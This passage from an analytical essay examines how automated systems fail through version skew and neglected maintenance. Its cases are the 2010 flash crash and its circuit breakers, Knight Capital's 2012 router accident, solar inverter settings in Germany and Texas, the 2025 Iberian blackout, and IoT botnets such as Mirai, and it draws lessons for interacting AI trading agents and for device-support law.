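The five-second halt gave slower buyers time to arrive and removed the advantage of being first. The 2014 draft recommended more short halts, each followed by an auction. A single success is weak evidence, since prices might have recovered then anyway. Soon after the crash, regulators extended the idea to individual shares. Under the first rule, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), exchanges stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five.

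That rule acted only after a large move. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement. *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, describes it as a way to prevent trades outside set price bands.

1. It averages a share's trading prices over the past five minutes to get a reference price, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*.
2. It sets a band around that price. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the original widths as 5 percent for large companies and 10 percent for most others, doubled near the start and end of the day. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25.
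3. If the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best offer to buy rises to the top, the share enters a "limit state". The LULD Plan website explains that the market then has 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at the limit.
4. If it doesn't, the share's main exchange stops trading for five minutes and may extend this by another five.

The rules began as a trial, and the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made them permanent and ended the doubling of the bands in the first 15 minutes of the day. The futures exchange has also widened its own safeguard. Under CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, a sudden move in a leading stock-index future briefly stops trading in the whole group of related futures and their options, so buying or selling pressure can spread to fewer markets.

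All these rules respond to prices. A faulty program can do enormous damage to its owner without moving prices that far.

### Nine years of unused code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settlement order, traces the accident to a router function called Power Peg.

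Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where an order could still activate it. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even after the parent was filled, but nobody noticed because it was no longer in use.

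In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which would open on 1 August. The new code was to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker that had switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, technicians copied the code to the router's eight servers over several days, but one technician missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

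The staged rollout gave no useful warning, probably because the orders that carried the flag did not arrive until the programme opened. When they did, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

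From about 8:01 that morning, some early orders for the same programme caused an internal system to send 97 automatic emails to a group of Knight employees. The emails identified the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not intended these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Even an employee who did might have struggled to understand the message, since it referred to a function that had been out of use since 2003 and described it as disabled, which sounds reassuring. The market did not open until 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate.

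Once trading began, Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They tried undoing the latest change, which is often a good first response, by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. This brought the old code back into use there while orders with the flag kept arriving, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

### Separating version skew from neglect

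Knight's engineers had accidentally run most of the comparison needed to identify the cause, which was a mismatch between orders that used the flag's new meaning and servers that still used the old one. The updated servers had processed the same kind of orders correctly, so the new code was not at fault. The failure spread when the engineers returned those servers to the old code, so running different versions across the eight servers was not the essential problem either. If Knight had also stopped sending orders with the flag, Power Peg would presumably have stayed idle, as it had for nine years.

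Version skew therefore started the accident, but the loss grew so large because neglect had left Power Peg without a working counter to stop it after it filled each customer's order. The blogger jrvarma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (2013), considered the failure to retest Power Peg in 2005 the worst mistake and the missed server perhaps the least serious. That ranking seems right about the size of the loss, though the missed server was also the easiest mistake to catch. According to the SEC, a simple double-check could have prevented the accident.

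Knight owned all eight servers, the router and the systems that sent orders to the router, so it could have compared the code on every machine in minutes. Separate companies whose agents exchange messages usually cannot inspect one another's software, so a similar mismatch between their agents would be harder to find.

### Limits that should have stopped the router

Regulators had already adopted a rule for this kind of accident, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and its main requirements took effect in July 2011. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches an exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or looks mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review the controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them.

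Knight had limits, but they weren't connected to the router. The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, and the router kept sending orders long after the account had passed it. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not raise alarms or show the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had a control on order prices, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

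The firm's reviews had missed these gaps because staff listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked. They did not ask what would happen if the router failed. An accident in October 2011 could have prompted that question. One of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent out prices based on it on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed only that system. Five months later, its chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, said only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule.

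Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the Market Access Rule. Jrvarma thought some of the charges went too far. He argued that code that receives its input only from other code would not normally repeat the earlier checks, just as a program does not ask for a password at every step. The analogy is weak for a router that turns one order into many, because Knight's earlier systems could check each customer's order and find nothing wrong. Only comparing the orders that left the router with those that went in would have revealed the fault.

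The price rules could not have replaced such a check. Knight's trading contributed to price moves of more than 10 percent in only 37 of the 154 stocks, so a rule triggered by a 10 percent move would not have taken effect in most of the others.

### Does the flash crash carry over to AI agents?

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the flash crash as their main historical example of "destabilising dynamics", meaning runaway effects among systems that respond to one another. They expect AI agents to cause more of these effects because competition favours agents that act faster than their human supervisors can follow, and because many seemingly different agents may all react to a signal in the same way if they rely on the same few models.

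They suggest that regulators could require systems to pause their interactions, or to return to earlier strategies when behaviour passes some threshold. They add that for the most important systems, it may be necessary to control whether models update at the same time.

Experiments published in 2026 support the concern about similar reactions. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. After removing the part of each decision that simply followed the gap between a share's price and its true value, they compared what was left. More capable pairs of models were more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. For a group of *N* models whose remaining decisions have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the group's average is

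(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second does not. In their data, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and no number of models could bring the variance of the average below 0.010, so using many models removes only about half of this risk.

Whether the similarity does harm depends on the information the agents share. In simulated markets, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. But in markets made up entirely of language models, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline when every agent also read false commentary that the estimate of true value it had been shown was 25 to 30 percent too high.

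Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, came closer to recreating the 2010 crash. They recorded how three language models traded one position, then built simulated markets with hundreds of agents that made decisions the same way. In a crash about the size of the 2010 one, 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2 to 17.3 percent, with no attacker or faulty code involved. This result comes from a simulation whose agents are cruder than the firms in Kirilenko and colleagues' records. In some runs, each agent sold everything in a single order.

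Trading pauses worked less well than the 2010 experience would suggest. In 300 runs that began with a false headline, the price-band rule for large American shares never halted trading, even though the market crashed in every run with 400 agents. Two other controls, very similar to ones Knight lacked, prevented both kinds of crash. One froze orders automatically without waiting for the language model, and the other ran outside the model and enforced a fixed limit on losses.

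Outside finance, a pause may be hard to arrange. The E-mini traded on a single exchange, which could see every order and stop them all at once. Like BGP routers, agents that negotiate by messaging each other over the internet have no such central point, and they often have no single number, such as a price, that would show when to stop.

Knight's experience also shows a risk in the proposal to return agents to earlier strategies. Restoring the old version made matters worse because incoming orders were still meant for the new one. A rollback is safe only if the systems that communicate with the program can still work with the old version, and an agent's owner may not know whether other companies' agents can.

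There is even less evidence about whether agents should update at the same time. The flash crash did not test this, and Ross and colleagues used only one family of models in each simulated market. Staggered updates might keep agents from all making the same mistake at once, but old and new versions would have to work together more often, as they did at Knight.

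## Power grids: old settings, shared thresholds and oscillations, 2005 to 2026

Power grids provide some evidence on whether automatic devices should all behave alike. In the 2010s, German grid operators had to refit hundreds of thousands of solar installations because too many had the same setting, and part of the repair was to give them different settings. Solar plants in Texas and power stations in Spain later disconnected in groups, partly because of settings that nobody had corrected.

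### How inverters affect one another

A grid carries alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. In Europe the normal frequency is 50 hertz, or 50 full cycles a second, and power stations across most of the continent share it. The frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. Grid operators keep some plants in reserve to correct either imbalance within seconds.

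Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place on a grid. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A long line supplies reactive power when it carries little current, so voltages tend to be high when lines are lightly loaded.

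Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts to alternating current. The inverter is a simple automatic agent, though it contains no language model. It continually measures frequency and voltage, and disconnects if either crosses a limit in its settings. The manufacturer or installer usually fixes those settings once, to suit the rules then in force, and may never revisit them.

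Although inverters on different roofs exchange no messages that they could misinterpret, as routers do, each one slightly changes the frequency and voltage that the others measure. If thousands react to the same measurement at once, the combined effect can be as large as the loss of several power stations.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Until 2011, German solar installations shut down automatically when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz, according to *Grid-related ancillary services* by the German economics ministry (BMWi). The rule was reasonable while solar power was rare. A frequency above normal means there is too much electricity, and the grid could easily spare a few small generators.

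Solar power then grew quickly. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from FNN, a German technical body for electricity networks, put solar's share of the country's electricity at more than 3.5 percent. That figure is averaged over day and night, and the share around noon in summer was much higher. The ministry cites a study by the consultancy Ecofys, which found that about 9 gigawatts of solar power could shut down at once if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz on a sunny day. The continental grid has about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve, enough to replace two very large power stations. A slight surplus of electricity could therefore have become a severe shortage within seconds.

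This was maintenance drift without version skew. The inverters worked as their makers intended and followed the rules, but the setting stayed the same while the number of installations grew. An owner who tested a single inverter would have found nothing wrong. Promptly updating every inverter to a new shared limit of, say, 50.5 hertz would only have moved the sudden loss to that frequency.

*Retrofitting of PV systems to solve 50.2 Hz problem planned* (2011) describes the solution, which was to reduce solar power gradually as the frequency rose from 50.2 to 51.5 hertz. If a 9-gigawatt reduction were spread evenly over that range, each rise of 0.1 hertz would remove about 0.7 gigawatts. The plan covered around 315,000 installations with a capacity above 10 kilowatts that had started operating after 1 September 2005. Work was to run from 2012 to 2014.

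A government regulation that took effect on 26 July 2012 made network operators responsible for the refit, according to the industry association's notice, BDEW's *Systemstabilitätsverordnung in Kraft getreten* (2012), so the work did not depend on each owner arranging it. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that 200,000 installations had been refitted by August 2014. The work was still slow because network operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers all had to take part.

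Some inverters were also hard to identify. The operators published a list of inverter types with the new frequency values for each, but some SMA and Schüco inverters displayed different names from those on the list. According to their *System Stability Regulation* archive, the operators had to add the alternative names in March 2013. An operator who needs to update other people's devices must first identify them, and the displayed name may not be reliable.

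The evidence for the danger is a calculation, because Germany never had the blackout that engineers feared. Frequencies as high as 50.2 hertz are very rare, and the 9-gigawatt figure applied only in unfavourable conditions. But the reasoning is simple, and NS Energy reported that other countries, including Italy, were also preparing refits.

### Texas solar plants that failed twice

Large solar plants in North America had similar problems. A short circuit on a power line disturbs the voltage for a fraction of a second, until automatic switches isolate the fault. Plants should stay connected through this, but many solar plants have not. The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, examined the loss of 1,200 megawatts during the Blue Cut Fire in California in 2016.

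Almost the same accident happened twice near Odessa, Texas, which makes it the most informative case on maintenance. In May 2021 a fault cut solar output by 1,112 megawatts. In June 2022 another fault caused 14 solar sites to lose an estimated 1,709 megawatts. Nine of the 14 had also lost output in 2021, according to ERCOT (2022), the Texas grid operator, and NERC had identified eight of those nine in its report on the 2021 event. The other five of the 14 had been undergoing construction tests, switched off or able to stay connected in 2021.

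NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar* explains why a known fault could remain. The largest loss in 2021 came from a protective function that disconnected an inverter when the timing of the grid's alternating current suddenly shifted. NERC had advised years earlier that such shifts should not disconnect inverters. The manufacturer eventually decided that other protections made the function redundant and now ships new inverters with it turned off, but this does not change inverters already in the field.

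Other inverters disconnected because they drove too much current during the fault. A new control method prevents this, but staff have to install it on site, and they were doing so only when plant owners asked. Owners have little reason to ask, since the inverters work well on almost every day of the year and a wider disturbance would mostly harm others. The German regulation avoided this problem by requiring the network operators to act.

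Neglect therefore explains part of the second Texas failure, and probably a large part, given that nine sites failed twice, but it does not explain all of it. The excess current came from how the inverters controlled themselves during a fault, and the remedy was still new when NERC described it, so an owner with the latest software could have had the same failure. ERCOT's count of repeat failures does not show how many plants would have stayed connected with every available correction installed.

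In *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, lists four more such events between March and June 2024. The largest, on 25 March, removed 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power. In all four, the equipment that isolates faults worked normally.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, a blackout hit mainland Spain and Portugal, affecting more than 50 million people. It was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and its first caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The 49-member panel found no single root cause.

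The grid first went through two oscillations, in which power and voltage swung up and down. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's account of them. The first began at 12:03 and repeated about every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced it to a converter, a device in the same family as inverters, in southern Spain. The second began at 12:19 and repeated every five seconds as distant parts of the European grid swung against one another. Operators reduced exports and reconnected power lines. This calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage, because the lines were now more lightly loaded.

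Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low at times during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch the rest on by hand and ran out of time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts |
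| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current links to France and Morocco are open |

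The events in the table formed a feedback loop. Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates the effect for a typical power factor of 0.98, at which a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of output. The first drop of 500 megawatts therefore removed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption and raised the voltage. The Granada transformer's disconnection removed another 165 MVAr. The voltage rose again, more plants reached their limits and disconnected, and each disconnection removed more absorption.

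Automatic safeguards in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. They respond to a falling frequency by cutting off customers, which helps when there is too little electricity. The main problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers can raise the voltage further. The panel also found that more inertia, the resistance to sudden frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of Europe.

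### Old rules and wrong settings in Spain

Spain had two sets of rules for voltage. According to its grid operator, REE, conventional power stations had to adjust reactive power as the voltage changed, under a procedure from 2000 called P.O. 7.4. Renewable plants came under a 2014 decree and usually followed a fixed power factor. Many of them could have controlled voltage too, but *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, points out that nobody required them to. It adds that REE had already identified the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a new rule.

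The rulebook was the slowest part to update in this case. Spain updated the procedure on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. Until then, the law had not allowed renewable plants to take part in voltage control, according to trade associations quoted by Strategic Energy. The new procedure took full effect only on 17 March 2026, according to trade bodies quoted in PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

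The panel also found that several large conventional stations met their reactive power target less than 75 percent of the time, the minimum the rules required, and that some seemed to run on the manufacturer's default settings. The rules set no standard for how quickly a station should respond and no financial penalty for missing the target.

Many plants also had protection settings that differed from the requirements. Some disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain let its 400-kilovolt network reach 435 kilovolts at times, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service.

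The 5-kilovolt difference between older and newer plants is the panel's closest finding to version skew, but the panel did not present it as the cause of the blackout. The underlying weakness was the design of the voltage control rules. A fall in output would have raised the voltage in the same way even if every plant had been new, identical and perfectly maintained, as long as they still ran at a fixed power factor. The wrong protection settings point to neglect or poor setup, and correct ones might have slowed the cascade.

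Nobody can say exactly how much the wrong settings contributed. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not establish why some plants disconnected, because their owners had no fault recordings. The exact order of events is also uncertain, because the clocks on different sites' equipment did not match closely enough.

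Companies involved in the dispute stress different causes. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, highlights more than 100 manual switching actions by grid operators that morning and notes that fewer large voltage-controlling generators were scheduled to run that day than on any other day of 2025. Both findings are compatible with the panel's account, but they emphasise the grid operator's decisions over the performance of power stations like those the two utilities own.

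### What operators could have seen beforehand

The usual measurements gave little warning. *Informe final sobre el apagón*, a post on the blog gruizlegal (2026), reproduces the part of the panel's report that compares the events with Europe's official scale for grid incidents. None of the oscillations met any of the scale's criteria. The voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The scale is meant for classifying incidents afterwards, but an alarm built on the same thresholds would not have gone off until plants began to disconnect.

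Part of the difficulty was that operators and protective relays often measured voltage at different points. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal European range of 380 to 420. As Albustami and Taha explain, a plant's protective relay often measures voltage on the other side of a transformer or inside the plant, where it may be higher. An operator watching the main network could therefore see a normal value moments before a plant disconnected because of high voltage.

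The proposed method estimates the voltage at each relay and checks whether the next likely event would push it over the relay's limit before other equipment could react. On a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the relays' reaction time. It requires the limit at each relay, and where a limit is unknown, it returns an inconclusive result instead of assuming that the grid is safe.

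Ordinary faults were an easier source of warning, though useful only if someone had a duty to act on them. EPRI found that high voltage had frequently disconnected plants and customers in Spain before April 2025, and it treats those disconnections as symptoms of a wider problem. The panel recommended that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation and correct any wrong settings. Texas had a similar warning in the first Odessa event, after which NERC named the plants that had failed. Most of them failed again 13 months later.

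### When a mixture of old and new is steadier

The German refit made a group of devices safer by making them less alike. In a small model, even unplanned differences in timing can help.

Suppose many devices correct a shared error, such as a frequency that is too high. Let *x*(*t*) be the error at step *t*, and let *g* be the total response, meaning the size of the devices' combined correction relative to the error they read. If all of them use current data, then

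x(t+1) = x(t) − g x(t)

With *g* at 1, the error disappears in one step. Between 1 and 2, the devices overshoot, but by less each time. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. If all the devices use data that is one step old, the last term becomes *g x*(*t*−1), and the error dies away only if *g* is below 1. Now let a share *s* of the total response come from devices that are one step behind:

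x(t+1) = x(t) − g(1 − s) x(t) − g s x(t−1)

This system is stable if *g* is below 1/*s* and, when *s* is less than one half, also below 2/(1 − 2*s*). The limit on *g* is 2.5 when 10 percent of the response is one step behind. It peaks at 4 when 25 percent is behind, falls back to 2 at 50 percent, and reaches 1 when every device is late. The table shows the error when *g* is 2.5 and the error is 100 both at the start and one step earlier.

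| Step | All current | A quarter one step behind | All one step behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −150 | −150 | −150 |
| 2 | 225 | 69 | −400 |
| 3 | −338 | 34 | −25 |
| 4 | 506 | −72 | 975 |
| 5 | −759 | 42 | 1,038 |
| 6 | 1,139 | 8 | −1,400 |

The mixture works because the late devices cancel part of the current devices' excess response. When current devices react too strongly, the error changes sign at every step. A late device reacts to the previous sign, so it pushes against the others. If too much of the response is late, the late devices create a slower oscillation of their own, which produces the limit of 1/*s*.

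An update could therefore cause instability here. With *g* at 2.5 and a quarter of the response one step behind, the group is stable. If an engineer brings the late devices up to date, the limit on *g* falls from 4 to 2 and the error begins to grow, although every device now has better information.

This result holds only under narrow conditions. Mixing helps most when the total response is already too strong. In the earlier example of two agents restocking a shelf, where *g* was 1.2, two current agents did better than a mixed pair. The delay must also be the right length. If the late devices are two steps behind, they push in the same direction as the current ones whenever the error alternates, and no mixture can raise the limit above 2.

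The model also assumes that all devices measure the same error and respond in proportion to it, but inverters with a 50.2 hertz cut-off do nothing until the frequency reaches that limit, then disconnect completely. Old software differs from old data, because an outdated program may read current data but react more strongly to it or misinterpret it. Variety also limits how many devices a single faulty update can reach, but the model leaves out this benefit.

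It is also not a reason to leave devices out of date. An engineer who knows that the total response is too strong can reduce it, so the group becomes stable without relying on neglected devices to offset the rest. But *g* is a property of the whole group, so the owner of a single inverter or AI agent cannot find it by testing that one alone. It also rises as others join, even if nobody changes a setting.

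## Abandoned internet devices and the botnets built from them, 2016 to 2026

German network operators could find old solar inverters because each one fed electricity into a grid that they ran. Nobody keeps a similar list of the cameras, video recorders and home routers connected to the internet. Such devices are called the Internet of Things (IoT), and many have weaknesses that let a stranger take control of them. A botnet is a group of devices that someone controls in this way, usually without the owners' knowledge. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the botnet's operator orders all of them to send traffic to one website until it can no longer serve its real visitors. Many botnet operators also rent out the devices' internet connections, so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary home.

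A router can run unattended for years because it needs only electricity and a connection, and it restarts by itself after a power cut. Its maker promises to fix and update the software only for a limited time, called the support period. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a warning that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines "end of support" as the point when a device's maker no longer monitors it for defects or issues fixes. The device still works as well as before, but maintenance drift sets in as people keep discovering flaws in its software that nobody will fix.

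### How researchers measured Mirai

Mirai, the best-known botnet of this kind, appeared on 1 August 2016. Each infected device looked for more devices to infect by contacting random internet addresses and trying common factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked it for seven months with a "network telescope", a block of 4.7 million addresses that only records incoming traffic.

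Those addresses make up about one in 900 of all IPv4 addresses. The researchers counted a device if it seemed to be probing at least five addresses a second across the internet, or 6,000 in 20 minutes. On average, six or seven of those 6,000 probes would reach the telescope, so the chance of missing such a device for the whole 20 minutes was only about 0.1 percent. Mirai's code set a normally random number in each probe to match the destination address, which made the probes easy to recognise. The telescope recorded 116.2 billion probes with this match during the study, compared with the 86 or so expected by chance.

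Mirai's probes came from 55.4 million addresses, more than 90 times the number of devices in the botnet at its peak. Internet providers often give a customer a new address, so a single camera can appear under many addresses over several months. The researchers therefore counted the devices that were probing at the start of each hour. By that measure, Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 at the end of November 2016 and had fallen to about 100,000 by the following February.

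Identifying the devices was harder, because Mirai shut down some of the services that can be used to determine a device's type. Antonakakis and colleagues matched the infected addresses with an archive of internet scans and identified the type or maker in 31.5 percent of the records. Most of the identified devices were security cameras, video recorders and home routers, and the makers included Dahua, Huawei, ZTE and Cisco.

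On 21 September 2016, Mirai sent 623 gigabits of traffic a second to the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. A month later, attacks on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter.

### Many of the devices were insecure when new

Mirai could infect devices whether or not they had been abandoned. A camera that left the factory with a widely known password was open to attack on its first day online, even if it was up to date and fully supported. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password in place, so the next probe could infect it again. Variety among devices gave little protection, as the researchers linked passwords in Mirai's code to 84 makers or types of device that all had the same basic design fault.

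The November peak came instead from a new version of Mirai that exploited a software flaw in the system internet providers use to manage home routers remotely. More than 900,000 customers of the German provider Deutsche Telekom lost their connection, according to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys. Deutsche Telekom then used remote updates to repair the routers quickly, with little effort from customers.

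Other network operators may also have helped to end the outbreak. The number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5 percent in five months, which Antonakakis and colleagues took as a sign that the company had acted.

They recommended automatic updates for all such devices, and warned that hundreds of thousands could remain in use without protection after support ended. They also suggested that every device report its model and software version to the local network, so that a home router could block outside access to a device with a known flaw until someone updated it. Their advice that makers share a few common operating systems carries more risk, because a flaw in a shared part affects every product that contains it.

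Development of Boa, a small web server program, stopped in 2005, yet in July 2026 Censys found more than 500,000 machines on the internet that still reported running it. Chip makers include Boa in the software kits they supply with their chips, and a camera company that uses one of these kits may not know it contains Boa. A camera can therefore be within its support period, receive regular updates and still depend on a program that nobody has maintained for two decades. Owners usually can't remove Boa, because manufacturers ship the software as a single sealed package. Censys's scans show only which program answers, so some of the machines it found may not be open to attack.

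### Three million devices in 2026

On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), their operators had taken over more than three million devices and sold access to other criminals. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits a second, nearly 50 times the 2016 attack on Krebs. The botnets' size is uncertain. Akamai, an internet company that helped with the operation, estimated that Aisuru and Kimwolf alone used one to four million devices.

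The authorities seized the botnets' control servers, but the devices were as easy to take over as before. Censys found that only 9 percent of Aisuru's reported servers stayed active after the operation, but within four months the number of known servers had more than doubled from its earlier level. The count relies on volunteers' reports, so closer attention may explain some of the rise. Kimwolf split into more than 20 competing botnets. Nokia researchers, cited by Censys, estimated that about one million devices took part in attacks each day before the operation and eight to nine million afterwards.

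Old routers are the clearest case of abandonment. The FBI warned in *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) that criminals were breaking into routers that no longer received fixes and using them for proxy services, which hide where a customer's traffic comes from. It added that routers from 2010 or earlier had probably lost support. Attackers still use very old flaws. Pogorelec's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026) reports that a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers still appeared in traffic that the security firm Zscaler blocked.

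Other botnets had little to do with lapsed support. Kimwolf mainly took over Android TV boxes through an engineering tool that was open to outsiders, a fault that new boxes could also have. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes that had been sold with malicious software already installed. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports that Google traced the software to the manufacturer, Videostrong, which sold criminals access to its customers' boxes.

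The Justice Department's figure of three million therefore includes supported devices with bad settings as well as unsupported ones, so it is not a count of abandoned devices. The department did not publish separate figures.

### Why nobody pays to fix them

An infected device usually keeps working, so its owner has little reason to look for a problem. Most of Mirai's devices used less than 250 bytes a second while searching for other devices to infect. Even during the attack on Krebs, 200,000 to 300,000 devices would each have needed to send only two or three megabits a second, roughly as much as a video call. The targets of the attacks bore the costs. Some targets of the 2026 botnets told the authorities they had lost tens of thousands of dollars, and some attackers demanded payment to stop.

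The maker already has the buyer's money. Suppose a company sells 100,000 cameras, and keeping their software secure would cost it $150,000 a year. Five years of support would then cost $7.50 per camera. A buyer might pay $4 more for a supported camera because it protects the buyer's own home, and the support might also prevent $10 of harm to strangers. The support would be worth $14 per camera in total, but the company would lose $3.50 on each camera by providing it.

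If buyers can't tell how long support will last, they have no reason to pay the extra $4, and a company that offers support loses the full $7.50. A law that makes companies state the support period could recover the $4, but it wouldn't make them account for the harm to strangers. To do that, a government would need to require a minimum support period or charge companies for the damage.

### Support periods in British and European law

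Since 29 April 2024, rules under Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act have required makers of consumer devices to publish the minimum period they will provide security updates, including the end date. The rules set no minimum length, so a company can offer very short support as long as it publishes the period. They also ban easily guessed passwords that many devices share, a ban that would have stopped much of the original Mirai outbreak. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

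The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. Article 13 requires makers to support a product for as long as people can be expected to use it, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Makers must also show buyers the month and year in which support ends. The Act covers software as well as devices. Most of it, including the support duty, applies only from December 2027 (Brombach 2026, *CRA Reporting*).

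The reporting duties came first, on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must meet the deadlines in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency:

- an early warning within 24 hours;
- a fuller notice with a first assessment within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

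The maker sends these through a single platform to national cybersecurity teams and ENISA. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice.

These deadlines work poorly for abandoned products. The first two start when the maker learns of the attack, and a company that no longer monitors a product may never find out. The 14-day period starts only when a fix exists, so it never starts if nobody fixes the flaw.

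The United States has instead put a duty on some owners, the federal civilian agencies, but not on private companies or households. A CISA directive of February 2026 gave the agencies three months to list the unsupported devices at the edges of their networks. It also gave them a year to replace those already past their end-of-support dates, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*.

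### Control, waste and devices already sold

Some owners dislike automatic updates because these give the maker control of a device after its sale. Videostrong used this control against its own customers, and attackers got in through Deutsche Telekom's remote-management system, which later helped to remove them. Owners may also have good reasons to delay updating, as did the engineer in Wisconsin whose corrected router software contained another known bug.

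The Cyber Resilience Act requires automatic security updates to be on by default where they are suitable, but lets owners postpone them or turn them off. This seems a reasonable compromise, since many people never change a default setting, though an owner can still refuse a fix that mainly protects other people. Makers must also keep security fixes separate from new features where technically possible, so that owners can get a fix without accepting other changes to the product.

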